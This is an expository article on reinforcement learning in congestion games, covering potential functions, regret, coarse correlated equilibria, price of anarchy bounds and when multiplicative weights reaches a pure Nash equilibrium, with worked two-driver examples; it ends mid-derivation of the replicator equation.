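# Reinforcement learning in congestion games: when learning agents reach a pure Nash equilibrium and when they do not

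## Congestion games and what it means to converge

A congestion game models players who compete for shared resources that become worse for each user as more players use them. The usual example is drivers choosing roads, but the model also describes traffic on communication links and jobs spread over servers. Robert Rosenthal, an American economist, introduced these games in 1973 and proved that every one of them has a pure Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player makes a definite choice rather than randomising, and no player can gain by switching alone.

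Rosenthal's theorem guarantees that every congestion game has a pure Nash equilibrium, but not that players will find one when they begin somewhere else, know little about one another and adjust by trial and error. Researchers study this question with learning rules, under which each player repeats the same game, sees what its choices cost and makes the lower-cost choices more likely. All the players learn at the same time, so the costs each one faces keep shifting. Under some rules play settles at a pure equilibrium, under others it settles at a point where the players keep randomising, and under others it never settles. Authors also use "converge" to mean several different things.

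### The game and its potential

A congestion game has a finite set of players and a finite set $E$ of resources. Each player chooses from a list of allowed sets of resources, such as the sets of roads that make up different routes. The load $\ell_e$ of resource $e$ is the number of players using it. Each of those players incurs a cost of $c_e(\ell_e)$, and a player's total cost is the sum over the resources in its choice. Costs usually rise with load, but the theorem does not require this. It does require that the cost of a resource depend only on how many players use it and be the same for all of them. Otherwise, the game can lack a potential.

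The proof rests on one function of the joint choice $s$, the potential:

$$\Phi(s)=\sum_{e\in E}\bigl(c_e(1)+c_e(2)+\dots+c_e(\ell_e)\bigr)$$

The potential is the sum of the costs players would incur if they joined each resource one at a time, with each player's cost set by the load on arrival, including that player. When costs rise with load, the players' total cost is larger than the potential, because early arrivals also incur the cost at the final load. A joint choice with low potential therefore does not always minimize the group's total cost.

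Now let one player switch while everyone else stays put. Resources in both its old and its new choice keep their loads. On a resource that the player leaves, the sum loses its last term, $c_e(\ell_e)$, which is exactly what the player was paying there. On a resource that the player joins, the sum gains $c_e(\ell_e+1)$, which is exactly what the player now pays. So the potential changes by the same amount as the mover's own cost. If players keep making moves that lower their own costs, one mover at a time, the potential falls at every move and no joint choice can recur. There are only finitely many joint choices, so the moves must stop, and they can stop only where no player has an improving move left. That is a pure Nash equilibrium. (Finitely many moves can still be a great many.)

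Any finite game that has a function with this property is an exact potential game. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that every such game is a congestion game, once the players' choices are relabeled as sets of suitably constructed resources. This works because a player's cost in a potential game is always the potential plus a term that depends only on the other players' choices. One resource for each joint choice $s$ reproduces the potential. Each player uses this resource when playing its part in $s$, and it costs $\Phi(s)$ when all players use it and nothing otherwise. The remaining term for player $i$ needs one resource for each combination of the others' choices. Player $i$ always uses this resource, and each other player uses it unless playing its part in that combination. Its cost is the term's value for that combination at load 1 and zero at higher loads.

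Such resources are unlike roads, and their costs can fall as the load rises. A theorem about congestion games with rising costs may therefore not cover all potential games, although a theorem about potential games covers all congestion games. Sign conventions also vary between papers. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) uses payoffs, so its players climb the potential, while players in papers that use costs descend it.

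### Two drivers, two roads

Take two drivers and two roads, A and B, and let the cost of a road equal its load.

| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Each driver pays | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 | 3 |
| A | B | 1 | 2 |
| B | A | 1 | 2 |
| B | B | 2 | 3 |

The game has two pure equilibria. In both, the drivers take different roads and each has a cost of 1. If both drivers are on the same road and one switches, that driver's cost falls from 2 to 1, the potential falls from 3 to 2, and the game reaches an equilibrium in one move.

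Learning can fail when both drivers move at once. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) use this case to explain why in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*. Both drivers start on A, switch to B to avoid the congestion, then switch back, and repeat this forever. Either move alone would shorten that driver's trip and lower the potential, but because both drivers move, the potential stays at 3.

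Most learning rules adjust probabilities instead of switching directly from one action to another, so the analysis also needs the potential function for players who randomise. Let $x$ be the probability that driver 1 takes road A and $y$ the probability that driver 2 does. Driver 1's expected cost is $1+y$ on road A and $2-y$ on road B. These are equal only at $y=\tfrac12$; for any other $y$, driver 1 strictly prefers one of the roads. The same holds for driver 2. So besides the two pure equilibria there is exactly one mixed Nash equilibrium, in which players randomise, at $x=y=\tfrac12$. Each driver's expected cost there is 1.5, compared with 1 in a pure equilibrium.

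The potential is 2 when the drivers separate and 3 when they collide, so its expected value is 2 plus the probability of a collision:

$$\Psi(x,y)=2+xy+(1-x)(1-y)$$

Writing $x=\tfrac12+a$ and $y=\tfrac12+b$ turns this into $\Psi=\tfrac52+2ab$. If both drivers raise or lower their probability of taking A by the same amount, $a=b$ and the expected potential is $\tfrac52+2a^2$, which has its minimum at the mixed equilibrium. If they change it by the same amount in opposite directions, $a=-b$ and the expected potential is $\tfrac52-2a^2$, which has its maximum there, so the mixed equilibrium is a saddle point. If only one driver moves away from it, $ab$ stays at zero and the expected potential does not change. The point is therefore an equilibrium, since neither driver gains by moving alone, but it is also fragile. Driver 1 loses nothing by drifting slightly towards A, and once it has drifted,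 driver 2 strictly prefers B, which gives driver 1 a reason to go further.

The same geometry appears with more players. In *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026) study games in which all players have the same choices and every resource's cost strictly rises with load. They prove that the expected potential is strongly convex, and so bowl-shaped, across the profiles in which all players use each resource with the same probability, and that its lowest point among those profiles is the only symmetric equilibrium. The potential curves downwards in directions that make the players' probabilities differ.

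The starting point can matter a lot. Two drivers who run the same deterministic rule from the same initial probability always have equal probabilities, so they never leave the line on which the mixed point is a minimum. Palaiopanos and colleagues plot such a run for one version of multiplicative weights, a rule that scales each choice's probability down according to its cost. The probability goes to one half and stays there. The rule has converged to a Nash equilibrium, but the drivers still collide every other day on average.

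The saddle disappears in a nonatomic game, which has so many players that each one has a negligible effect on the costs. (Games with finitely many players who each affect the costs are "atomic".) The sum in the potential becomes an integral, $\sum_e\int_0^{x_e}c_e(u)\,du$, where $x_e$ is the amount of traffic on resource $e$. With one unit of traffic, two roads, and a cost equal to the share of traffic on the road, the potential is $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the share on the first road. This function is strictly convex, and its minimum is at $x=\tfrac12$, where half the drivers take each road and nobody needs to randomise. In the game with two drivers, the saddle is where each driver picks either road with probability one half, so a convergence result for one setting is weak evidence about the other.

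### Near-equilibrium and regret

Learning rules rarely reach an equilibrium exactly in finite time, so most theorems use the ε-Nash equilibrium, a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. The largest gain any player can get by switching alone is the profile's gap, or "exploitability". Suppose driver 1 takes A with probability 0.9 and driver 2 takes A with probability 0.2. Each has an expected cost of 1.26. Driver 1 could lower this to 1.2 by always taking A, and driver 2 could lower it to 1.1 by always taking B, so the gap is 0.16.

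A small gap does not show which equilibrium is nearby. If both drivers take A with probability 0.55, the gap is only 0.055, but they collide slightly more than half the time. A theorem that guarantees a small gap without specifying a pure equilibrium therefore allows players to stay close to the saddle.

Regret compares a player with its own past. After $T$ rounds it is the total the player has paid, minus what the best single fixed choice would have cost against the same play of the others:

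$$R_i(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_i(s^t)-\min_{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_i(k,s_{-i}^t)$$

Here $s^t$ is the joint choice in round $t$, $s_{-i}^t$ is the other players' part of it, and $k$ runs over player $i$'s choices. The two drivers who keep switching together each incur a cost of 2 in every round. Staying on A would have given either driver a cost alternating between 2 and 1, or 1.5 on average, so each driver's regret grows by an average of 0.5 per round. A no-regret rule is one whose average regret per round goes to zero whatever the other players do.

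If all players have low regret, their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint choices, possibly correlated, in which no player would do better on average by committing to a fixed choice in advance. For example, suppose a coin toss sends one driver to A and the other to B. Each driver has a delay of 1, while a driver who had committed to A beforehand would share it with the other driver half the time and have an average delay of 1.5. If every player's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\varepsilon T$, then no player could have gained more than $\varepsilon$ per round on average by making a fixed choice against the others' recorded choices. This bound applies to the record as a whole and does not limit the gap in any single round.

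### Senses of "converge"

Let $g(t)$ be the gap of the strategies the players use in round $t$. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2025) defines three guarantees, from strongest to weakest, for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's loss is the other's gain. The definitions carry over to congestion games with the gap above. In each, $f(T)$ is a bound that shrinks to zero.

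- Last-iterate: $g(T)\le f(T)$ for every $T$. The strategies in use come close to equilibrium and stay close.
- Random-iterate: $\frac1T\sum_{t\le T}g(t)\le f(T)$. A round picked at random is close to equilibrium on average, though bad rounds may keep turning up.
- Best-iterate: $\min_{t\le T}g(t)\le f(T)$. Some round was close. The players may have no way of telling which one, and may have moved away since.

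Papers in this field often call the middle one a "time-averaged" guarantee, which is easy to confuse with a guarantee on the gap of the players' average strategies. The jumping drivers each spend half the rounds on A, so their average strategies are exactly the mixed equilibrium, with gap zero, but the gap in every actual round is 1. Much of the intuition about averaging comes from two-player zero-sum games, where low regret does bring the average strategies to equilibrium. In congestion games, low regret instead controls the average distribution of joint choices, and the limit is a coarse correlated equilibrium, not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues construct two-player potential games in which regret matching, a well-known learning rule, gets within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds but needs a number of rounds exponential in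 $1/\varepsilon$ to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The three guarantees in the list go together for some rules, but Cai and colleagues prove that they need not. Their main case is optimistic multiplicative weights, a variant that counts the latest round's costs twice. In two-player zero-sum games with two choices each and a fully mixed equilibrium, its best-iterate gap shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$, with the same constant for all such games. No bound on the average gap that holds for all these games can shrink faster than $1/\log T$, and no bound on the last iterate's gap that holds for all of them can shrink to zero. The rule still converges in the last iterate in each individual game.

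The two statements about the last iterate are compatible because the waiting time depends on the game. The hard examples have an equilibrium that uses some choice with a tiny probability δ. After at most about $\frac1\delta\log\frac1\delta$ rounds, play is far from equilibrium for about $1/\delta$ consecutive rounds. So however long one waits, play will still be far from equilibrium in some game with a small enough δ. These rates do not carry over to congestion games, but the distinction between converging eventually and converging within a stated number of rounds does. Even a stated number of rounds may include a constant that is small in one game and very large in another.

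### What the players observe

Guarantees also depend on what a player learns after each round. With full feedback, it learns what each of its choices would have cost. Theorists, including Palaiopanos and colleagues, often assume instead that each player sees the expected cost of every choice given the other players' current probabilities, which makes the process deterministic.

With semi-bandit feedback, a player learns the cost of only the resources it used, while with bandit feedback it learns only the total of those costs. For example, a driver whose route has three road segments sees delays of 3, 4 and 5 minutes with semi-bandit feedback, but only the 12-minute total with bandit feedback. The two kinds of feedback are the same in the two-driver example because each choice is a single road. On larger networks, seeing the individual delays is valuable because the number of possible routes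 can grow exponentially with the number of roads, and a delay observed on one road is informative about every route that contains it. In *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023) set out to find a learning rule whose convergence speed does not depend on the number of routes. In *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, Dadi, Panageas and colleagues (2024) use only total costs and prove convergence in a number of rounds polynomial in the numbers of players and resources and in $1/\varepsilon$.

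Even these labels are not quite standard. Michou and colleagues call their setting semi-bandit, but their players also see how many others used each resource they chose, or know the cost functions and can work out that number.

These distinctions resolve some apparent contradictions. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, report that multiplicative weights lead to pure equilibria in almost all atomic congestion games, where "almost all" excludes games with specially balanced costs. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that a version of the same rule can cycle forever in the two-driver game. But Kleinberg and colleagues analyse a process in continuous time, which corresponds to vanishingly small adjustments, whereas the cycling drivers make very large adjustments of fixed size.

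Panageas and colleagues (2023) and Michou and colleagues (2026) both report convergence to Nash equilibrium. The 2023 result bounds the average gap, at a rate of $T^{-1/5}$, and does not specify which equilibrium is nearby. The 2026 result bounds the expected gap in every round, at a rate of $t^{-1/3}$, and shows convergence to the symmetric equilibrium. For two drivers, this equilibrium is the saddle that Kleinberg and colleagues' process tends to leave. Michou and colleagues reach it by adding a penalty for differing from the other players, which makes the surface curve upwards in the directions where it previously curved downwards.

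Because of that penalty, Michou and colleagues' basic rule lacks one of the two guarantees that Panageas and colleagues give for theirs. Under either rule, the gap shrinks if everyone adopts it, but only the rule from Panageas and colleagues also guarantees low regret to any one player who adopts it, whatever the others do. Against an opponent who always takes road A, Michou and colleagues' learner keeps choosing A part of the time, although B would have half the cost.

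## Why low regret is not enough

If every player uses a no-regret rule, the total cost in many congestion games stays within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. But play need not settle. Players with no regret at all can cycle through the same joint choices forever, even when none of those choices is a Nash equilibrium.

### From regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Write down the joint choice in every round, and let $\sigma_T(s)$ be the fraction of the first $T$ rounds in which the players chose $s$. An average over rounds is then an expectation under $\sigma_T$. Dividing the definition of regret by $T$ gives

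$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\sigma_T}[c_i(s)]-\min_k\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\sigma_T}[c_i(k,s_{-i})]=\frac{R_i(T)}{T}$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium the left side is at most zero for every player, so any positive value is the amount by which the record violates player $i$'s condition. If everyone's average regret vanishes, so does the violation. Both expectations vary continuously with the distribution, and the distributions over finitely many joint choices form a closed and bounded set. Every limit point of $\sigma_T$ is therefore an exact coarse correlated equilibrium, and the distance from $\sigma_T$ to the set of such equilibria shrinks to zero. (The record may still wander about inside the set.)

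The violation shrinks at the same rate as average regret, which is $1/\sqrt T$ for multiplicative weights and follow the regularized leader, as *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (2023) notes.

Conversely, every coarse correlated equilibrium can arise from no-regret play. If its probabilities are all multiples of $1/m$, the players can cycle through $m$ rounds in which each joint choice appears in proportion to its probability, and no player has positive regret at the end of a cycle. *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*, by Monnot and Piliouras, establishes a strong equivalence of this kind between no-regret play and coarse correlated equilibria. So an argument that uses only the no-regret property can prove only those facts about the record of play that hold for every coarse correlated equilibrium.

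### Zero regret without settling

Suppose the two drivers from the earlier example repeat the following four rounds.

| Round | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Each pays | Driver 1 if always on A | Driver 1 if always on B | Driver 2 if always on A | Driver 2 if always on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | A | B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | B | B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
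| 4 | B | A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both drivers average 1.5, the same as each would have averaged by staying on either road, so regret is zero after every fourth round. In between it never exceeds 1, so average regret vanishes at the rate $1/T$. Yet the drivers collide in half the rounds. Each time driver 2 ends a collision by switching roads, they reach a pure equilibrium, and driver 1 leaves it in the next round by switching to driver 2's road.

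Each of the four joint choices has a weight of one quarter in the record. Two drivers tossing independent coins, as in the mixed equilibrium, would produce the same record in the long run. The record is therefore a Nash equilibrium as a distribution, even though the gap of the choices in use alternates between 1 and 0.

In this game, zero regret allows collisions in at most half the rounds, and only the uniform distribution reaches that limit. This is because a distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when neither collision, (A,A) or (B,B), is more likely than either separation, (A,B) or (B,A). The drivers who keep switching together collide every time, so their play is not a coarse correlated equilibrium.

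Half is still a poor result, because a driver who ignores the other and tosses a fair coin each morning also has an expected cost of 1.5, whatever the other driver does. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) generalise this to identical resources whose cost is a power of the load. They prove that at the equilibrium where everyone picks a resource uniformly at random, each player's expected cost equals the lowest that player could guarantee against opponents who randomise independently and try to raise that cost.

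A no-regret rule can follow the four-round cycle. Each driver follows the script as long as the costs match it, and switches permanently to an ordinary no-regret rule at the first mismatch. Regret before the switch is at most a small constant, and the ordinary rule limits it afterwards. Each driver therefore has low regret against any opponent, yet two such drivers cycle forever. The rule is contrived, but it shows that a convergence proof needs some further fact about how the players learn. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, for example, relies on the particular form of multiplicative weights. Requiring players to move one at a time, and only for a sufficient gain, would also break this cycle.

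The four-round cycle passes through pure equilibria, but an example in Roughgarden (2015), *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, never reaches one. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and the cost of using a resource equals its load. In a pure equilibrium the players use four different resources, and each has a cost of 1. In the example, they instead cycle through all the joint choices in which two players share one resource, the other two have one each, and the three occupied resources are either 0, 2 and 4 or 1, 3 and 5. Each player's cost averages 1.5. If a player always used the same resource, that resource would be outside the occupied set half the time, and the player would be alone on it at a cost of 1. The other half of the time, the player would share it with one other player on average, at an average cost of 2. The overall average would also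 be 1.5, so no player has regret. But in every round three resources are empty, and either of the two players who share could cut its cost from 2 to 1 by moving to one of them.

Players in this cycle overlook a simple improvement. The next resource up from the one a player is using (counting 0 as next after 5) is always empty, so a player who always shifted up by one would have a cost of 1 in every round. Ordinary regret misses this improvement because it compares a player's record only with fixed choices. Swap regret counts it, because it compares the record with the best rule of the form "whenever I chose this, choose that instead". *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) notes that if every player's average swap regret vanishes, play converges to the set of correlated equilibria. This set is smaller and excludes Roughgarden's cycle, but it does not exclude the two drivers'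 cycle. In the rounds when driver 1 is on A, its costs are 2 and then 1. On B they would have been 1 and then 2, so swapping would not have helped. The same holds for its rounds on B and for driver 2.

Players can also have low ordinary regret while behaving in a way that is hard to call learning. A choice is strictly dominated if some other choice has a lower cost whatever the other players do. Piliouras and colleagues construct congestion games with linear costs, and no-regret rules again designed for the purpose, in which every player uses a strictly dominated choice in every round while average regret falls as $1/T$. A player who stuck to one dominated choice would build up regret, because the choice that dominates it is one of the fixed alternatives against which regret is measured. The players must therefore rotate among several dominated choices, each with its own better replacement,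 so that no single replacement does well over the whole cycle.

### What low regret does secure

The "price of anarchy" is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any joint choice. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) replaced the equilibrium cost in this ratio with the total cost, averaged over time, of players whose regret vanishes. For congestion games with costs linear in load, $c_e(x)=a_ex+b_e$ with $a_e$ and $b_e$ non-negative, two groups had shown independently in 2005 that a pure equilibrium costs at most $5/2$ times the optimum. Blum and colleagues' main result on congestion games was that the same bound holds for no-regret play, whether or not it converges.

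Roughgarden, who first published the argument in 2009, explained why the number does not get worse. It starts from an inequality that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used in 2005. For all non-negative integers $y$ and $z$,

$$y(z+1)\le\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13z^2$$

(Whole numbers matter here: the inequality fails at $y=1$, $z=1.5$.) Let $s$ be any joint choice, with loads $x_e$, and let $s^*$ be an optimal one, with loads $x^*_e$. Write $C$ for total cost. If player $i$ alone switched from $s$ to its part in $s^*$, each resource it then used would have a load of at most $x_e+1$. Add this up over all players, so that resource $e$ appears $x^*_e$ times, and apply the inequality with $y=x^*_e$ and $z=x_e$:

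$$\sum_i c_i(s^*_i,s_{-i})\le\sum_e\bigl(a_e(x_e+1)+b_e\bigr)x^*_e\le\tfrac53C(s^*)+\tfrac13C(s)$$

In a pure equilibrium no player gains by switching, so $C(s)$ is at most the left side. Rearranging gives $C(s)\le\tfrac52C(s^*)$.

For repeated play, use the same inequality in every round and average. The definition of regret says that player $i$'s average cost exceeds the average cost of always playing $s^*_i$ by at most $R_i(T)/T$. Therefore

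$$\frac1T\sum_{t\le T}C(s^t)\le\tfrac52\,C(s^*)+\tfrac32\sum_i\frac{R_i(T)}{T}$$

and the last term vanishes. The argument never needed $s$ to be an equilibrium, except to rule out a gain from switching to $s^*_i$. Since $s^*_i$ is the same in every round, low regret rules out that gain on average. Roughgarden calls games with an inequality of this type "smooth", and proves that for congestion games the method always yields the best possible worst-case bound, even for pure equilibria alone.

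Both cycles above are well within the limit. The drivers' total cost averages 3, compared with an optimum of 2, and the four players' total cost averages 6, compared with an optimum of 4. The ratio is 1.5 in both cases.

Some pure equilibria do reach $5/2$, so the bound is correct as a worst case, but the standard examples are weak evidence that ordinary learners would end up at such equilibria. Piliouras and colleagues find that the bad equilibrium in these examples is always a saddle of the potential, because the construction makes players exactly indifferent between staying and leaving. In the three-player example, it has the highest potential in the game, and any rule that steadily lowers the potential moves away from it.

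The condition on $a_e$ and $b_e$ can also fail in realistic models. Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a machine that takes one second for a first task and two for each later one, since it must reset in between. Its cost is $2x-1$, which is positive and rising at every load from 1 upwards but has a negative constant term. With such costs the ratio has no upper limit. If a road in the example with two drivers and two roads costs 0.01 for a driver alone and 0.1 for each of two who share it, then $c(x)=0.09x-0.08$, and the four-round cycle still has zero regret. Each driver now averages 0.055, which is 5.5 times the optimum of 0.01. More generally, if the cost is $h$ when sharing and $h^2$ alone, the ratio grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. The drivers collide exactly as often as before and their incentives are the same up to scale, so the ratio is higher only because the baseline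 has changed.

### The busiest link

The $5/2$ bound applies to total cost, and outcomes can be much worse by other measures. In load balancing, jobs of various sizes each choose one of $n$ identical links, and a job's cost is the total size of the jobs on its link. An operator may care most about the "makespan", the load on the busiest link.

In a pure equilibrium, the makespan is less than twice the optimum. Let the busiest link have load $L$, and let $w$ be the size of some job on it. That job does not gain by moving, so every other link has a load of at least $L-w$, and $L$ exceeds the average load by less than $w$. The optimal makespan is at least the average load and at least $w$, so $L$ is less than twice the optimum. For mixed equilibria, Blum and colleagues cite a tight bound on the ratio that grows as $\log n/\log\log n$. They prove that the ratio for no-regret play can grow at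 least as fast as $\sqrt n$, which is exponentially worse than the mixed bound. With only two links, the worst ratio is $3/2$ for both mixed equilibria and no-regret play.

Suppose 100 jobs of size 1 choose among 100 links. In each round, ten jobs share one link and the other 90 have a link each. The jobs take turns on the shared link, and the assignment rotates so that, for each job, the other 99 use every link equally often. A job's link has a load of 10 in a tenth of the rounds and 1 in the rest, which averages 1.9. If the job always stayed on one link, it would share that link with 0.99 other jobs on average, for an average load of 1.99. No job has regret, yet the busiest link carries ten times the optimal load in every round.

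| How the 100 jobs play | Average cost per job | Load on the busiest link |
|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | 1 | 1 |
| Each picks a link uniformly at random (mixed equilibrium) | 1.99 | about 4 on average |
| No-regret cycle | 1.9 | 10 |

Jobs in the cycle have a slightly lower cost on average than at the mixed equilibrium, even though the busiest link is far more crowded. Regret depends on a player's average cost, and each player joins the crowd only occasionally, so the crowding has little effect on that average. The choice of no-regret rule matters a great deal to an operator who cares about the makespan. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the equilibria of one atomic game often differ vastly in social cost, which is why their convergence theorem for pure equilibria improves on a guarantee from regret alone.

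### Large populations

No-regret play is more efficient when there are many small players. Blum and colleagues show that its total cost approaches the optimum if jobs far outnumber links and the links' speeds are not too different. In a nonatomic game, low regret also brings play to equilibrium, at least on average.

The earlier example of one unit of traffic on two roads, whose costs equal their shares, shows why. If a share $x$ takes the first road, the average driver's cost is $x^2+(1-x)^2$. A driver who used each road half the time, regardless of traffic, would have an average cost of $\tfrac12$, which is lower by $2(x-\tfrac12)^2$. The best fixed road costs no more than this even split, so average regret is at least the average of $2(x_t-\tfrac12)^2$, where $x_t$ is the share in round $t$. If the share alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, the average driver's cost is 0.82 and regret grows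 by at least 0.32 per round. Average regret can approach zero only if the share is close to $\tfrac12$ in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

This conclusion does not apply to the two atomic drivers. If they take A with probabilities $\tfrac12+a$ and $\tfrac12+b$, each has an expected cost of $1.5+2ab$, compared with 1.5 for the even split. Unlike a square, the product $ab$ can be negative, so gains in some rounds can offset losses in others. In the four-round cycle, $ab$ alternates between $\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$, and each driver's average cost is 1.5.

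Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, prove the general result for nonatomic games with non-decreasing costs. The potential $V$ is convex, its minimisers are exactly the equilibria, and its slope in the direction of a route is proportional to that route's cost. Let $\mu^t$ be the traffic pattern in round $t$ and $\mu^*$ an equilibrium. A convex function lies above its tangents, so $V(\mu^t)-V(\mu^*)$ is at most what the population would have saved in that round, at the costs then prevailing, by using $\mu^*$ instead. Summed over rounds, those savings are at most the population's total regret. The average excess potential therefore goes to zero with average regret. Since the excess is never negative, bad rounds cannot cancel against good ones, and the pattern must be close to equilibrium in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. By convexity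 the average pattern approaches equilibrium as well. (Krichene and colleagues give later rounds less weight, both in the averages and in regret.)

Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010), in work first published in 2006, showed that traffic in routing games is within ε of equilibrium on all but a fraction ε of days, after a time that depends polynomially on the players' regret bounds and on the steepest slope of any cost function. In *Fast Routing under Uncertainty*, Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021) show that multiplicative weights converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ when costs fluctuate at random. They add that accelerated methods reach $1/T^2$ when costs do not fluctuate.

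These results still allow an occasional bad day, however late. To make the traffic pattern itself converge, Krichene and colleagues add a condition on the learning rule: its updates must approximate the replicator equation

$$\frac{d\mu_p}{dt}=\mu_p\,\frac{\bar\ell(\mu)-\ell_p(\mu)}{\rho}$$

Here $\mu_p$ is the share of a population on route $p$, $\ell_p$ is the cost of that route, $\bar\ell$ is the population's average cost and $\rho$ is an upper bound on costs. Routes with below-average costs gain traffic, and routes with above-average costs lose it. Multiplicative weights meets the condition if its step sizes $\gamma_t$ shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. Each update is then a step of length $\gamma_t$ in the direction given by the equation, plus an error that becomes negligible relative to the step, so play follows the equation's solutions more and more closely.

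Along a solution of the replicator equation, the potential falls until all the routes in use have the same cost. That need not be an equilibrium, because an unused route may have a lower cost and the equation never moves traffic onto an unused route. The proof uses low regret to rule this case out. The approximation to the replicator equation makes the potential converge to some value. Low regret makes the potential's average converge to the minimum, so that value must be the minimum and the traffic pattern converges to the set of equilibria.

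For multiplicative weights, the stated result also requires the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum. Steps of $1/t$ satisfy this requirement, but the bound on average regret then shrinks only as $1/\log T$. Steps of $1/\sqrt t$ give a bound that shrinks much faster, on the order of $\log T/\sqrt T$, but they violate the requirement. Krichene and colleagues used steps of $20/(10+t)$ in a simulated network with two populations and three routes for each. Route shares can swing widely at first under such a schedule, but in the simulation they settled at the equilibrium as the steps became smaller. Piliouras and colleagues show that traffic can oscillate forever, even on two identical roads, if the step size is fixed and too large.

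The theorem applies to the traffic pattern of a whole population. Krichene and colleagues ensure the pattern follows the rule by having everyone in a population start from the same probabilities and update them in the same way. They also assume that all players use the same sequence of step sizes, and leave open whether play still converges when players learn at different rates.

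## Multiplicative weights: when it converges to a pure equilibrium

Multiplicative weights with small steps brings players to a pure equilibrium in almost all congestion games and from almost all starting points. Low regret alone is not enough to guarantee this. The exceptions include starting points that lead to a saddle point, such as when the two drivers start with identical strategies.

### The two update rules

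Let $p_{i\gamma}$ be the probability that player $i$ makes choice $\gamma$, let $c_{i\gamma}$ be the expected cost of that choice given the other players' current probabilities, and let $\hat c_i=\sum_\gamma p_{i\gamma}c_{i\gamma}$ be the player's expected cost overall. Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the player's step size, not the ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium. The linear rule multiplies each probability by $1-\varepsilon_ic_{i\gamma}$ and rescales:

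$$p_{i\gamma}(t+1)=p_{i\gamma}(t)\,\frac{1-\varepsilon_i c_{i\gamma}(t)}{1-\varepsilon_i\hat c_i(t)}$$

The exponential rule uses the factor $(1-\varepsilon_i)^{c_{i\gamma}}$ instead:

$$p_{i\gamma}(t+1)=\frac{p_{i\gamma}(t)\,(1-\varepsilon_i)^{c_{i\gamma}(t)}}{\sum_{\gamma'}p_{i\gamma'}(t)\,(1-\varepsilon_i)^{c_{i\gamma'}(t)}}$$

For the linear rule, $\varepsilon_i$ must be small enough to keep $1-\varepsilon_ic$ positive at every cost $c$ the player could face. Palaiopanos and colleagues call such step sizes admissible. Both rules keep positive probabilities positive and zero probabilities at zero, so a player who starts with zero probability on a road never tries it.

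Take the two drivers again, but halve the costs, so that a driver pays ½ alone and 1 when sharing. Every step size below 1 is then admissible. Suppose driver 1 takes road A with probability 0.6 and driver 2 with probability 0.4, and both use $\varepsilon=0.5$. Driver 1 expects to pay $(1+0.4)/2=0.7$ on A and 0.8 on B. The linear factors are 0.65 and 0.6, so the new probability of A is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.65}{0.6\times0.65+0.4\times0.6}=\frac{0.39}{0.63}\approx0.619$$

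The two costs are swapped for driver 2, so its probability of taking A falls from 0.4 to about 0.381. The expected potential starts at 1.24, half its earlier value, and falls to about 1.236. If the drivers continue, driver 1 takes A with probability 0.90 after ten rounds and above 0.99 after seventeen.

The exponential rule would have moved driver 1 to 0.617, almost the same value. The two rules differ more when steps are large. With $\varepsilon=1-e^{-10}$, just below 1, the same pair of costs multiplies driver 1's odds of taking A by 1.5 under the linear rule and by 2.7 under the exponential one. Steps that large can make the exponential rule cycle.

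### Small steps and the replicator equation

One step of the linear rule changes a probability by

$$p_{i\gamma}(t+1)-p_{i\gamma}(t)=\varepsilon_i\,\frac{p_{i\gamma}(\hat c_i-c_{i\gamma})}{1-\varepsilon_i\hat c_i}$$

The exponential factor $(1-\varepsilon_i)^{c}$ equals $1-\varepsilon_ic$ plus terms of order $\varepsilon_i^2$, so for small steps it produces the same change to first order. Give all players the same $\varepsilon$, let each round last $\varepsilon$ units of time, and shrink $\varepsilon$ to zero. Both rules become the replicator equation:

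$$\frac{dp_{i\gamma}}{dt}=p_{i\gamma}\,(\hat c_i-c_{i\gamma})$$

Krichene and colleagues' equation for traffic has the same form, but its variables are shares of a population rather than one player's probabilities.

The expected potential $\Psi$ falls along this equation. When a player moves a little probability from one choice to another, $\Psi$ changes in proportion to the difference between their costs. Adding up all the movements gives

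$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt}=\sum_{i,\gamma}c_{i\gamma}\,p_{i\gamma}(\hat c_i-c_{i\gamma})=-\sum_i\sum_\gamma p_{i\gamma}(c_{i\gamma}-\hat c_i)^2$$

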